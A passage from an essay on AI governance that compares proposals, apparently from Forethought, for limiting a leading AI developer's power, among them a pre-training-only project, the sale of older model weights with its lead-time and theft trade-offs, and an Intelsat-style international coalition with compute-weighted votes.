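| Pre-training project | One project, limited to pre-training and safety testing | Private companies that adapt and sell nearly as good models | The project could ignore its limits |
| Central approval | Several companies, with permission for each big step | Their customers | Whoever grants permission gains power |
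| Cheap access to nearly the best models | The leader | Anyone who pays, through the leader's own computers | The leader can cut users off |
| Sale of older models' weights | The leader | Rival developers, on their own computers | More copies for thieves to steal |

The pre-training project would make the strongest models but could not sell AI services itself, so it could not charge monopoly prices, and several companies would compete for customers. But its staff would still have the best models before anyone else. Forethought itself asks what would make a project obey such rules once it had become extremely powerful. Competition does not depend on companies obeying such rules, since a company that withholds its best products loses customers to its rivals.

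The proposal that comes closest to limiting the lead directly would require the leader to sell other AI projects the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. At the growth rates used earlier, the leader passes that level about ten and a half months before it trains its best model, so the buyers would be at most that far behind. If AI research sped up until effective compute grew tenfold every month, they would be only one month behind.

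The limit therefore allows a shorter lead in time exactly when a runaway lead is most likely, which makes it harder to seize power. But it also gives the leader less time to slow down or prepare defences. Each buyer is also another target for theft. If five buyers each had a 5 percent chance of having the weights stolen, the chance of at least one theft would be 23 percent.

Countries could also hold the lead jointly. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* includes a draft treaty for such a project, though its author presents it as work in progress. Elsewhere, Forethought compares projects under the United Nations, a single government, private companies and a coalition of countries, and discusses Intelsat as a model. Intelsat, founded in 1964, was an international organisation that ran communications satellites as commercial infrastructure and gave members votes based on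 how much they had invested.

A US-led coalition with similar rules might attract the American government because it could keep its leading position. But if votes were proportional to compute, the United States, with over 70 percent of the world's total, could pass even decisions that require a two-thirds majority on its own. Other countries would gain real control only if the treaty capped the American vote or required their consent for the most important decisions, such as training a much stronger model.
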